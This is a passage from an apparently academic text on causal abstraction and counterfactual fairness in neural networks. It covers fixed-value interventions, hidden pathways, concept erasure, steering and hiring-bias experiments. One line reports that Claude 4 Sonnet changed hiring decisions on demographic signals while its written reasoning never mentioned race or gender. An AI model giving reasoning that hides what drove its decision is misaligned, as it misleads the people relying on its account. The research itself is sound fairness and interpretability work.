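Let b be Emily's application, with five years of experience, and let b′ be the same application with the name James. Let s* be a source input, such as another man's application with nine years of experience. Let N* be the network with its activation at the aligned site replaced, on every input, by the activation that s* produces there.

1. The alignment is exact, so N* gives Emily's application the answer that H gives when A is set to its value on s*. That is H's answer for a man with five years.
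2. For the same reason, N* gives James's application the answer that H gives for it with A set to that value.
3. The two applications differ only in A, so H's variable for qualifications has the same value for both. Once A is also the same, H gives them the same answer.
4. N* therefore gives them the same answer.

In symbols,

$$N^*(b) \;=\; H_{A \leftarrow A(s^*)}(b) \;=\; H_{A \leftarrow A(s^*)}(b') \;=\; N^*(b').$$

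The middle step is easiest to see when the expected answers are the network's own answers to edited applications. Putting the same man's name on Emily's and James's applications makes the two texts identical. With an exact alignment, N* therefore gives each application the answer the network would give if every application had that same name on it. This guarantee covers only the gender signals that the edits change.

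The proof needs four premises:

- some input produces the fixed value;
- for that value, N* matches H on both members of every pair;
- the members of a pair differ only in A, as the fairness claim defines it;
- in H, gender reaches the answer only through A.

### Why an arbitrary vector can fail

Zur drops the first premise, writing that "any intervention that we choose on our high-level variable will achieve counterfactual fairness". The thesis gives the example of overwriting a site of 12 numbers with (1, 2, ..., 12). The reasoning is that a fixed vector cuts the path from the text to the site, so the text's gender can no longer affect the answer. But the fixed vector cuts only that path, and it may open another that the site's usual values had been blocking.

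A small network shows how. Let q be an applicant's qualifications, and let z and w be two activations that each equal +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The output is

$$q + z + w\,(1 - z^2).$$

On every real input z² is 1, so the last term vanishes and the output is q + z. Let H be the model that outputs qualifications plus gender, and align gender with z. Any swap sets z to +1 or −1, so the last term stays at zero. The output is then the base's q plus the source's gender, which matches H's output on all pairs, so the alignment is exact.

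| Value of z | Output for a man | Output for a woman | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not overwritten | q + 1 | q − 1 | 2 |
| Fixed at 1 | q + 1 | q + 1 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | q + 1.25 | q − 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0 | q + 1 | q − 1 | 2 |
| Fixed at 2 | q − 1 | q + 5 | −6 |

Fixing z at 1 removes the gap, as proved. Fixing it at 0 restores the whole gap, because the output becomes q + w. Zero is the most natural choice here, since it is both the zero vector and the midpoint between the average man and the average woman, two of the fixed vectors that Zur later tests in real models. Fixing z at 2 triples the gap and reverses it.

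An ordinary network can get the same result at z = 0 without the squared term. The last term becomes ReLU(w − |z|) − ReLU(−w − |z|), where a ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Both units output zero on every real input, but their difference is w when z is 0.

The stronger wording omits a restriction in the formal theory. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues match a site's activations to high-level values only if some input produces those activations. The match is therefore undefined at z = 0, and H makes no prediction there. Zur's stronger claim would follow from an exact abstraction under Beckers and Halpern's original definition, which requires every low-level value to have a high-level counterpart. Every vector would then represent some gender, and the network's output would have to match H's output for that gender. The example fails this test because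 no single gender in H gives the output q + w. The thesis defines causal abstraction by interchange interventions, which is too weak a premise for the stronger claim.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a normally inactive route, such as the one through w or the one through the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' example. The paper gives a circuit that sorts activations into two classes, with two natural activations in each. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0), a member of the second class, makes the circuit assign it to the first, so the intervention appears to succeed. But the only hidden unit that produces the new answer outputs zero on all four natural activations.

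Such pathways may be rare in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested four language models on tasks that included choosing "he" or "she". Of the standard interventions that produced the source's answer, at most 0.8% depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. This is only mildly reassuring about zero vectors, because the experiments did not overwrite sites with zeros and the check for unusual neuron values can miss hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, the check caught 80–94% of the cases in which individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual. Choosing a vector close to natural activations isn't a reliable safeguard either. On the pronoun task, the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the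 genuine successes did.

Grant and colleagues also show that swapping parts between natural activations can produce an unnatural one. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc. The fairness proof covers such cases, because exactness requires the model to give the right answer for every combination of a base with a source's value.

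An auditor who doesn't want to treat every applicant as a man can average scores instead of activations. They run each application twice, once with a value from a man's application and once with a value from a woman's, and average the two scores. The proof shows that each run gives Emily and James the same score, so their averages are also the same. In the small network, the average is q for everyone, whereas averaging the activations first gives the full gap of 2.

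### What an imperfect alignment leaves

Zur acknowledges that real alignments score below 100%. For a yes-or-no decision, we can work out how much unfairness a given failure rate allows. Let e be the rate at which N* fails to match H for the chosen source value, and suppose for now that it is the same for both members of a pair. H expects the same answer for both, so if N* matches H on both, the two answers agree. If N* fails on both, they also agree, because each is the opposite of the expected answer. They differ only when N* fails on exactly one:

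$$\Pr[N^*(b) \neq N^*(b')] \;=\; 2e - 2\Pr[\text{both fail}] \;\le\; 2e.$$

At 85% accuracy, e is 0.15, so the answers can still differ on up to 30% of pairs. The answers would differ on 25.5% of pairs if the failures were independent, and on none if N* failed on both members of a pair whenever it failed on one.

Errors on 30 per cent of pairs may be worse than the original problem. Suppose the unmodified network answers differently on 100 of 1,000 pairs. After the repair, N* might wrongly reject the woman's version in 150 pairs and wrongly accept the man's version in 150 others. The number of unequal pairs would triple to 300, and the men's acceptance rate would be 30 percentage points above the women's. If the errors favoured men and women equally often, the acceptance rates would match, but 300 pairs would still get unequal answers.

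With an original disparity of 10%, the bound guarantees an improvement only when accuracy exceeds 95%. A repair that changes nothing can reach exactly 95%. If the fixed value comes from a man's application, the unmodified network already gives the expected answer on every man's version and on 90% of the women's versions. It fails on 5% overall, so the bound is 10%, the same as the original disparity.

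When the two failure rates differ, the bound is their sum. They may differ if b is a real application and b′ is an edited copy, because the edited text may be less like the text the researcher used to train the alignment. Failure rates of 5% on the originals and 15% on the copies allow unequal answers on up to 20% of pairs. Similarly, for numerical scores, if N*'s score is always within 5 points of H's, its scores for the two members of a pair can differ by up to 10 points.

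IIA doesn't determine e in this formula, because it averages over sources as well as bases, while the repair uses one source for everyone. Suppose 70 of 100 sources give the expected answer on every base, and the other 30 give it on half the bases. The IIA is then 85%. A value from one of the 70 makes the network fair on these inputs, but a value from one of the 30 could leave unequal answers on every pair. An auditor should therefore choose the source first, then measure that source's failure rate over many applications. An auditor who chose the source for its high score needs new applications for this measurement.

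A perfect score on a sample does not prove that an alignment is exact. If 1,000 independent applications produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which allows unequal answers on up to 0.6% of pairs. Geiger and colleagues mention a stricter measure from 2019, which takes the largest error over all interventions instead of the average. That measure would support a claim about every applicant, but for yes-or-no answers a single failure gives the worst possible score, and a sample cannot rule out failures outside it.

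The tested pairs must also resemble the applications that the employer will receive. Li and colleagues showed that an alignment can work on one region of inputs and fail on another. Suppose that N* never fails on applications written in prose but fails on exactly one member of every pair written as bulleted lists. A test set of prose alone would show no failures. If a tenth of the test applications are lists, e is 5% and 10% of the test pairs get unequal answers. If 60% of the employer's applications are lists, 60% of pairs drawn from them would get unequal answers.

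Context can have the same effect. In an extended version of their circuit, Grant and colleagues found that one patch produced the intended class when a separate context value was below 0.75, but a third class when it was above 0.75. Without the patch, the context value would have had to exceed 1 to produce the third class. Testing the patch only at context values below 0.75 would not have revealed this.

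### Pairs that differ in more than the attribute

The third premise depends on which fairness claim the alignment is meant to support. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adapts the definition by Kusner and colleagues to prompts. It builds both prompts from the same template and content and changes only the demographic information, so the premise holds by construction for the word-swap claim. Because the responses are open-ended text, its standard is similar behaviour on the task instead of identical output. The fixed-value proof still works under this standard if "the same answer" means the same result on a specified behaviour, such as whether a letter offers an interview.

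Full counterfactual fairness compares Emily's application with one that has seven years of experience. The two texts have different qualifications in H, so the third step of the proof doesn't apply. N* can therefore give them different answers even if the alignment for inferred gender is exact.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) makes both kinds of pair for each dataset. In one set, only the protected attribute changes. In the other, a language model also changes the features it predicts the attribute would affect. To check whether these changes are consistent with one another, the researchers estimate a causal graph from the data, but they treat the resulting score as a practical substitute, not as evidence of exact causal effects.

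A wrong population graph can produce pairs on which an unfair model passes. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) gives an example in which race affects a feature X₁, X₁ affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys:

$$X_1 = S + U + \epsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \epsilon_y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \epsilon_2.$$

Here S is race, coded 0 or 1, Y is salary, X₂ describes the car, and the ε terms are random noise. Suppose an analyst reverses the last arrow and assumes that the car affects salary. The analyst's counterfactual pairs then leave the car unchanged when race changes. A model that predicts salary from the car alone gives the same prediction for both members of each pair, but its predictions differ by 1 in the true counterfactuals. An alignment tested on the analyst's pairs would reflect the same mistake, however accurate it was.

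### Other routes to the answer

The last premise concerns the graph of H. In Zur's general statement, H has an input, a variable A and an output that mimics the network, but the statement doesn't specify how else the output may depend on the input. If the output depends directly on the applicant's name, fixing A does not ensure that H treats Emily and James alike, and the proof fails at its third step.

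If all the influence of gender in H passes through A, an exact alignment rules out a second route in the network for the values that the swaps cover. Suppose the output is q + z + w, with z and w again +1 for men and −1 for women, and the aligned site contains only z. Under H, a woman's application should score q + 2 after it receives a man's value, but the swap gives q + 1 − 1, or q. Every swap between a man and a woman gives a score different from the one H predicts.

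A test that compares only yes-or-no answers can fail to detect such a miss. If the network answers yes to any score above zero, and every tested applicant has a q of either 5 or −5, gender never changes the answer for these applicants, so every swap passes. But with z fixed at 1, a borderline male applicant with a q of −0.5 scores 1.5 and gets a yes, while a woman with the same q scores −0.5 and gets a no.

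In a transformer, it is easy to overlook a second route for gender information. Attention may already have copied the applicant's gender from the first name to later tokens, and overwriting the aligned site doesn't undo that. A "she" further down the page is another route, and if the test applications contain names but no pronouns, a perfect score is no evidence about it. For fairness, whether any route remains after the edit matters more than whether the site lies on the route the network normally uses, which was the question in the dispute over dormant routes.

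### Fair answers can still be bad answers

A model that rejects everyone is counterfactually fair because it always gives the same output. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* includes a constant predictor of this kind in a test on American census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and race was the protected attribute. The constant predictor had no measured unfairness and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a model that used all the data. Two methods that relied on what the researchers took to be the true causal graph were right 74.5% and 74.8% of the time, hardly better than the constant predictor.

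An exact alignment isn't necessary for fairness, because overwriting the entire final-token activation after the last layer with one fixed value makes every applicant's answer identical. The advantage of an exact alignment is that the repaired network N* gives the answers that H would give if everyone had the same gender, and those answers still depend on qualifications. An auditor who checks only that Emily and James get equal answers can't tell this repair from one that has destroyed the model's ability to judge applications.

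Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable even with a perfect repair, like the small loss Kusner and colleagues found for law students. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) compares the best predictor that satisfies perfect counterfactual fairness with the best unrestricted predictor. It proves that the fair predictor's extra error depends entirely on how the outcome and the protected attribute are related in the underlying causal model.

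Someone also has to choose the fixed value. Suppose the hiring model requires seven years of experience from women and five from men. With an exact alignment, using a value from a man's application sets the requirement at five years for everyone, and using one from a woman's application sets it at seven. Both versions are counterfactually fair with respect to inferred gender, but the first accepts Emily, who has five years of experience, and the second rejects her.

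## Ways of changing the activations

An exact alignment justifies one repair, which is to hold the aligned site at a value that some real application produces. Researchers also use several other edits, often because they lack an exact alignment or have labelled examples instead of matched pairs.

### Replacing the attribute's part of the activation

Four of the edits have the same form. Let h be the activation at the aligned site, and let the columns of V be perpendicular directions of length one that span the attribute subspace. The edit removes the part of h that lies in the subspace and puts a constant c in its place:

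$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h + Vc.$$

Only the constant differs:

- To hold the site at a value from a real input s*, set $c = V^{\top}h_{s^*}$.
- To average over groups, take the average activations of women's and men's applications, $m_1$ and $m_0$, and set $c = V^{\top}(m_1 + m_0)/2$.
- To project the subspace out, set c = 0.
- To learn a constant, let gradient descent choose c.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing gender and the second qualifications. Emily's application gives (−1, 5), and the same application with James's name gives (3, 5). Using James's value turns both into (3, 5). If −1 and 3 are also the group averages, the midpoint turns both into (1, 5), and projection turns both into (0, 5). Setting the first number to any constant makes the two activations equal, so the four edits remove gender equally well at this site. The answers can still differ, because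 later layers respond differently to 3, 1 and 0, and a midpoint or a zero may open a hidden pathway even when the alignment is exact.

The midpoint gives both groups equal weight, while an average over all applicants would give more weight to the larger group. If four in five applicants were men, that average would be 2.2 here, much closer to the men's value. Projecting the gender direction out, which sets everyone's value along it to zero, is riskier still because zero may be far from the data. If women's activations averaged 40 along the direction and men's 44, projecting it out would shift women by 40 on average and men by 44, to remove a difference of 4.

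A learned constant comes from minimising something like

$$\sum_{(b,b')} \big|N_c(b) - N_c(b')\big| \;+\; \lambda \cdot (\text{loss on the task}),$$

where $N_c$ is the edited network and λ sets how much the task matters. Without the second term, a constant that made the model reject everyone would be a perfect solution. Even with it, gradient descent may settle on a vector unlike any real activation, which works on the training pairs through a route that ordinary inputs never use.

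All four edits act at one place, so they leave any copies of gender at other tokens.

### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

When there are labelled applications but no pairs, a researcher can aim to make gender unreadable instead. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest change that does this for linear classifiers. Let μ be the average activation, Δ the difference between the average woman's activation and the average man's, and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of the activation's numbers, with Σ⁺ its (pseudo)inverse. For an attribute with two values, their formula reduces to

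$$r(h) \;=\; h - \frac{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(h-\mu)}{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}\Delta}\,\Delta.$$

The fraction measures how far an application lies towards the women's side, allowing for numbers that vary a lot or vary together. The formula then moves the activation back by that many multiples of Δ, which gives the two groups the same average. If every number has average zero and variance one, and none are correlated, the formula becomes ordinary projection, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

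If both groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess. For any convex loss, which includes the usual training losses, replacing each activation with its group's average never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. Since the two averages are equal, the classifier then gives everyone the same output, so its original loss was no lower than that of a constant guess.

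The guarantee concerns average loss, so it does not ensure that a hiring decision based on a cut-off is independent of gender. Suppose that after erasure the women's activations lie at −2 and 2 along some direction and the men's at −1 and 1, so both averages are zero. A model that accepts anyone above 1.5 still accepts half the women and none of the men. An MLP can also compute the distance from zero, which separates the groups perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary can still separate the groups after LEACE. Since a transformer has MLPs in every layer, erasing gender at one layer does not stop later layers from using it. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply the method to each layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing.

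There is a deeper problem when the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose 40% of female applicants and 60% of male applicants are qualified, and that within each level of qualification women and men have the same average activation. Write $\mu_q$ and $\mu_u$ for the averages of the qualified and the unqualified. The overall averages of women and men then differ by

$$(0.4 - 0.6)\,(\mu_q - \mu_u).$$

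This is zero only if $\mu_q = \mu_u$, and then a linear classifier can't detect qualifications either. So an eraser that equalises the overall averages but keeps some of the qualification signal must leave a difference between equally qualified women and men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves this for any associated pair of binary labels.

Their experiments used images, not text. With chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A variant that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the linear accuracy lost under LEACE, without leaking much more information about the tube. This variant is closer to what an employer usually wants from the hiring model, but it needs labels for who is qualified,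 and past managers' decisions are a poor source of them.

### Mediation analysis

Before editing a component, it helps to know how much of gender's effect passes through it. Mediation analysis measures this. Let b be an input, b′ its edited copy, and Z a component such as a neuron or a layer. For a numerical output,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= N(b') - N(b),\\
\text{direct} &= N_{Z \leftarrow Z(b)}(b') - N(b),\\
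\text{indirect} &= N_{Z \leftarrow Z(b')}(b) - N(b).
\end{aligned}$$

The direct effect is the change in the output when the text changes but the component keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the text stays the same but the component takes the value it would have had under the changed text. These are the same ideas as in the population graph, except that the mediator is part of a network rather than a variable such as education.

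Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models by studying gender in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues measure effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set that neuron to the value it has when the word is "man".

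The effects were concentrated in small parts of the model. In sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she...", the researchers changed the pronoun and measured whether the model still preferred an ending that fits a nurse. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, and changing ten of them had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six of those ten were in layers 4 and 5. For single neurons and the simpler "said that" sentences, the word embeddings and the first hidden layer mattered most. The total effect on the nurse-and-farmer sentences mostly grew with model size, from 0.12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 1.05 in the largest.

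These numbers measure more than unfairness. If GPT-2 had no stereotype about nurses and gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", the ratio there would be 1. The ratio after "man" would rightly still be about 13, so the total effect would be 12. Changing "nurse" to "man" also removes the profession, so the pair differs in more than gender.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction in which the high-level model is a chain from input to mediator to output. A component is a complete mediator if its indirect effect equals the total effect. A complete mediator is a good candidate for editing, but it may carry a lot of information besides gender. For example, the whole activation at the final token after the last layer is always a complete mediator.

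### Adding a steering vector

Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation of every input:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The vector is usually the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. Steering is popular because it is simple and often changes behaviour a great deal, but it is an odd way to remove an attribute. For any pair,

$$(h_{b'} + \alpha v) - (h_b + \alpha v) \;=\; h_{b'} - h_b.$$

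Adding (2, 0) to both of the earlier activations gives (1, 5) with Emily's name and (5, 5) with James's. Emily's activation is now at the original midpoint, James's has moved farther from it, and the gap between them is still 4. Any reduction in unfairness must therefore arise in later layers.

It can arise, for example, when probabilities approach 0 or 1. Suppose the model's final step converts a score into a probability with the logistic function, and that Emily's application scores −0.5 and James's version scores 0.5. Their probabilities of a yes are 38% and 62%. If steering raises both scores by 3, the probabilities become 92% and 97%. The gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 5, but the scores still differ by 1, and nearly every application now gets a yes.

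The most detailed test of steering as a route to counterfactual fairness is *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, by Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran. It uses TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer that reads tables instead of text and predicts a label for a new row from labelled rows. There are two datasets, both with race as the protected attribute. One describes children who may have a urinary tract infection. The other, COMPAS, covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.

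The researchers computed steering vectors from both kinds of counterfactual record in the framework: flipped records, which change only race, and model-written records. For these vectors, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote the second kind, with instructions to avoid stereotypes. The researchers discarded the model-written records that conflicted with the estimated causal graph, which left 271 of 398 for the infection data and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS.

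To decide where to steer, "Causal abstraction for counterfactual fairness in neural language models" removed each layer's contribution in turn and measured how much of the effect of race disappeared. Removing layer 10's contribution eliminated 1.6% of the effect, and removing layer 9's eliminated 1.3%. No other layer exceeded 0.4%. Either no single layer is responsible for the effect, or the other layers compensate when one is missing. The paper still steered at layer 10. Layers are numbered from 0, so only layer 11 and the final decoder come after it, and the whole reduction from steering has to arise there.

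The table gives the changes at α = 75, in percentage points. The effect of race is the average difference in predicted probability between a record and its counterfactual.

| Records used for the vector | Tested on | Effect of race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, flipped | Infection | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Infection, flipped | COMPAS | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, flipped | Infection | −12.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
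| COMPAS, flipped | COMPAS | +16.5 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Infection, model-written | Infection | −2.1 | 0 |
| Infection, model-written | COMPAS | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, model-written | Infection | −8.8 | 0 |
| COMPAS, model-written | COMPAS | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |

The effect fell in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, it fell slightly until the strength reached about 40, then rose. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the flipped COMPAS records caused this, because other features closely correlated with race stay unchanged in those records. More generally, they suggest that a vector from flipped records partly encodes how the model responds to unrealistic inputs, which would explain both the larger effects and the larger side effects. The two kinds of record also differ in number and filtering, so the comparison is only suggestive.

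Anderson and colleagues conclude that the model represents race similarly across tasks, since a vector from one dataset usually worked on the other. This conclusion seems too strong. Both COMPAS vectors reduced the effect more on the infection data than on COMPAS, but one would expect a vector that encodes race as COMPAS presents it to work at least as well on COMPAS. A large shift in any of many directions might have a similar effect, and they compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, not with one steered by a random vector of the same length. The zeros for accuracy are also less reassuring than they look, because on the small infection set, steering with vectors from model-written records changed probabilities without changing any predicted label. A repair that changes no labels would leave every yes-or-no hiring decision as it was.

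The reductions came mainly from the direct effect, which Anderson and colleagues interpret as the effect of race that does not pass through correlated features. But their formulas use layer 10 as the mediator, so the direct effect is the effect of race that bypasses that layer, whether or not it involves a feature such as prior offences.

### Retraining the network to match a graph

The edits so far accept the network as it is. Interchange intervention training changes its weights until a chosen high-level model fits. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, fix the alignment in advance and minimise

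$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(H_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b),\; N^{\theta}_{\Pi(Z) \leftarrow \Pi(Z)(s)}(b)\Big),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. This is the reverse of distributed alignment search, which freezes the weights and looks for the site. If the loss reaches zero on every pair, H is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example computes "p and q". The first hidden unit is 0.45p + 0.05q, the second is 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network is right on all four inputs. But with the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 0, swapping the first unit, which should carry p, gives a sum of 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. The network then outputs "false", although p and q are now both true in H. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%. One training update corrected all six and left the ordinary behaviour unchanged.

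For fairness, it may be better to choose an H in which gender affects the answer, but only through the gender site. Training would then push all of gender's influence through that site, and holding the site at a real value afterwards would remove the influence. This would supply the alignment that the fixed-value proof requires, to the extent that the loss is near zero on new applications as well as on the training pairs. A more obvious H has no arrow from gender to the answer, but training then rewards the network for giving the same answer whatever value a swap puts in the gender site. The network can do this by ignoring the site and reading gender from somewhere else.

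In practice, researchers add this loss to the ordinary one, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}.$$

Retraining can also alter abilities unrelated to hiring. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues noted in 2025 that no state-of-the-art model had an architecture or loss function designed around interpretability.

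### Editing models that screen job applicants

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested an internal edit on a task very like Emily's. The researchers gave models real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

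With a simple prompt, the four open models they tested had gaps in interview rates of under 2 percentage points. Then they added a company's name and location to the prompt, along with a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not remove the gap.

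It was hard to predict when the gap would appear. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated it, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The edit is a version of the midpoint method. Karvonen and Marks took average activations for each group from a separate set of model-written scenarios, and divided each number in the difference Δ by its standard deviation, so that numbers which vary a lot would not dominate. They scaled the result to length one to get a direction u, then moved every activation to the midpoint along it:

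$$h' = h - \big(u \cdot h - t\big)\,u, \qquad t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u \cdot m_1 + u \cdot m_0\big).$$

They did this for race and gender together, at every token position and in every layer, so that the edit also reached copies of this information that an edit at one site would miss.

After the edit, the gaps in the open models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the texts had no names and only a college affiliation suggested race, such as Howard or Morehouse versus Georgetown or Emory. This is good evidence that the edit generalises, because the directions came from different texts with explicit signals.

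It left only small gaps in decisions, even though it did not fully erase the attribute. If Δ is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, for example, then u is proportional to (1, 0.5). Removing u leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4) between the groups, nearly a third of the original length, whereas LEACE would leave no difference.

The damage to other abilities varied. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

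| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Simple projection worked on Mistral and Gemma-2 in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the cause, and they chose the midpoint for this reason. In settings that had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, so the gaps closed without the model starting to accept or reject everyone.

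A gap in interview rates is an average, however, so the results support a claim about groups more directly than a claim about Emily.

Later work supports the finding of bias more than it tests the repair. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search for hidden biases and found the same racial and gender preferences on the same dataset. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) studied 29 models and 177 occupations. Instruction-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often, and there is no reason to expect an edit for race and gender to remove that bias. A comparison of ten models before and after instruction training found that it made the preferences for women and Black candidates about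 five times as large.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026) report a less consistent result in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They gave a modified version of the task to three smaller models and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. They did not test the edit, so this is not a failed replication of it. Their prompts contained a role and a résumé, much like the simple setting in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias.

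Inside the models, Fuentes and Mueller found group differences along a direction that they took to represent expertise. Adding this direction raised the hiring rate of Gemma-2-2B from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. But in Llama-3-8B, where the direction also controlled decisions, rejected candidates often scored higher on it than accepted ones. A direction that changes decisions when added may not be the one the model normally uses to make them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues caution more generally that steering can change a part of the activation that never varies across real inputs. Swapping activations between inputs would leave that part unchanged.

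Narrower edits can also go wrong. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026) switched off selected sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B. This reduced stereotypes linking race and gender to professions while preserving the model's ability to recognise what names suggest. On tasks about education, switching off features chosen by the same method increased bias.

### Choosing a method and its controls

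Every edit here requires access to the model's activations, and retraining requires access to its weights. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out that people who use a commercial model through an interface must rely mainly on instructions in the prompt. They can also remove names, though not every clue to gender. For someone with full access, the choice of method depends mostly on what data they have.

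| Method | What it needs | A sensible choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a real input | A tested alignment, and therefore pairs and training to find it | The claim concerns individuals |
| Midpoint of group averages | Group labels or pairs | There is no reliable alignment, or gender has many copies |
| Projection | A direction or subspace | Activations are centred near zero |
| Learned constant | Pairs, a measure of task performance, and training | Real values leave too large a gap |
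| LEACE | Group labels, but no pairs or gradient training | The next step is a linear classifier |
| Steering vector | Pairs or two labelled groups, and a strength to tune | The aim is to shift answers, not to equalise pairs |
| Interchange intervention training | Pairs, a high-level model, and retraining | No existing site fits well |

Finding a direction does not always require labels. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans) extracts a gender direction by weighting inputs using the model's own probabilities.

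For the hiring model, holding the site at a real value seems the best starting point if the alignment has passed its tests. If it has not, the midpoint edit at every layer is better supported by evidence than steering. The edit's directions may still need checking on each new kind of prompt, because Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces generalised poorly even between similar tasks.

The basic control is a random subspace of the same dimension, since almost any disturbance can shrink a gap by making the model less sensitive to its input. A fair control should also move activations about as far as the real edit does, which matching the dimension does not ensure. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely moves the activation, while a learned direction may contain far more. For steering, a fair control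 is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

It is also useful to compare internal edits with deleting names and pronouns from the application. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* examined a method that removes gender features from a classifier of short biographies, and found that sparse autoencoders were unnecessary for its success on that dataset. If deleting words works as well as an internal edit, the test is too easy to show that the edit has any advantage. Applications in which a college or a hobby suggests gender are a harder and more informative test.

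An auditor should measure damage by testing the edited model on unrelated tasks, such as MMLU, and on tasks where gender is relevant, such as working out whom "she" refers to. The model should still prefer an applicant with nine years of experience to one with two. Anyone who tries many strengths or constants should choose among them using one set of applications and report results on another, including those for strengths that widened the gap.

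## Two complete studies: gender in BERT and GPT-2, race in Gemma and LLaMA

Two studies applied the whole procedure to language models. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a model's representation of a protected attribute, overwrote it with a fixed value, and measured the bias that remained. Zur studied gender in BERT and GPT-2, now very old models, in 2023. Nguyen and Tan studied race in 2025, using small Gemma and LLaMA chat models that made admissions and hiring decisions. Neither study removed the bias while keeping the model able to perform its task.

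### Gender and joy in BERT

Zur's version of BERT rates how much joy a sentence expresses. In the high-level model H, the rating depends on both the joy in the sentence and the gender of its subject. A good alignment between H and BERT therefore confirms that gender, which ought to be irrelevant, affects BERT's rating.

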